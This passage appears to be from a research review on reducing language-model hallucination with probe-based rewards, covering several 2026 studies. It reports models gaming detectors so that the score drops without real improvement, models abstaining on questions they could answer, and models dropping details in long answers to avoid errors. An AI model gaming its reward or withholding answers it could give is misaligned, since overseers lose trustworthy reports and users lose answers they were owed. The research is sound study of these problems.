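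The model learned from the notes partly to be accurate and partly to admit mistakes. The probes caught 56 out of 100 hallucinations. Of these, the model correctly fixed about 12, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24. The 44 that the probes missed got no note, and they probably include many confident false beliefs. Even when the probes catch such a belief, the model has to write the correction itself, and if it has learned only the wrong answer, the best it can do is retract.

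Optimising a model against a detector can lower the detector's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), adding a nearly perfect correctness probe to a small model's reward made the model's performance collapse. Prasad and colleagues read the reward from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could affect the score only through the text it wrote. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

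*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains a system in which one part plans searches, another selects evidence and a third writes the answer. All three receive the same reward, which rises the more closely the answer matches a reference answer and falls with the hallucination risk that a probe-like classifier estimates from the model's attention heads. An "I don't know" gets almost no reward for matching the reference, so it can't score higher than a correct answer, but it may still score higher than a wrong one.

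Simpler rewards can easily upset this balance. *KARL* (2026) finds that a model rewarded only for right answers stops saying "I don't know" and still hallucinates often. An alternative is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1, so the model should answer only when p is above 0.5.

In practice, this reward can make a model abstain too readily. The training method compares each response with others to the same question. Suppose a model gives seven wrong answers to a hard question and one "I don't know". The average reward is −0.875, so the abstention scores well above average and becomes more likely. After training on many hard questions, the model may start abstaining on questions it could have answered. *KARL* therefore adjusts the reward to what the model can answer correctly,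 and trains it to answer before training it when to abstain.

In a long answer, a model can also leave out details it might get wrong, which is less obvious than declining to answer. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) argues that scoring only the claims a model makes ignores what a good answer should contain, and adds a reward for covering the points the question calls for. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested a published method that rewards factual answers. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 percentage points on biographies and 2.8 on another set of questions, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the answers became less detailed.
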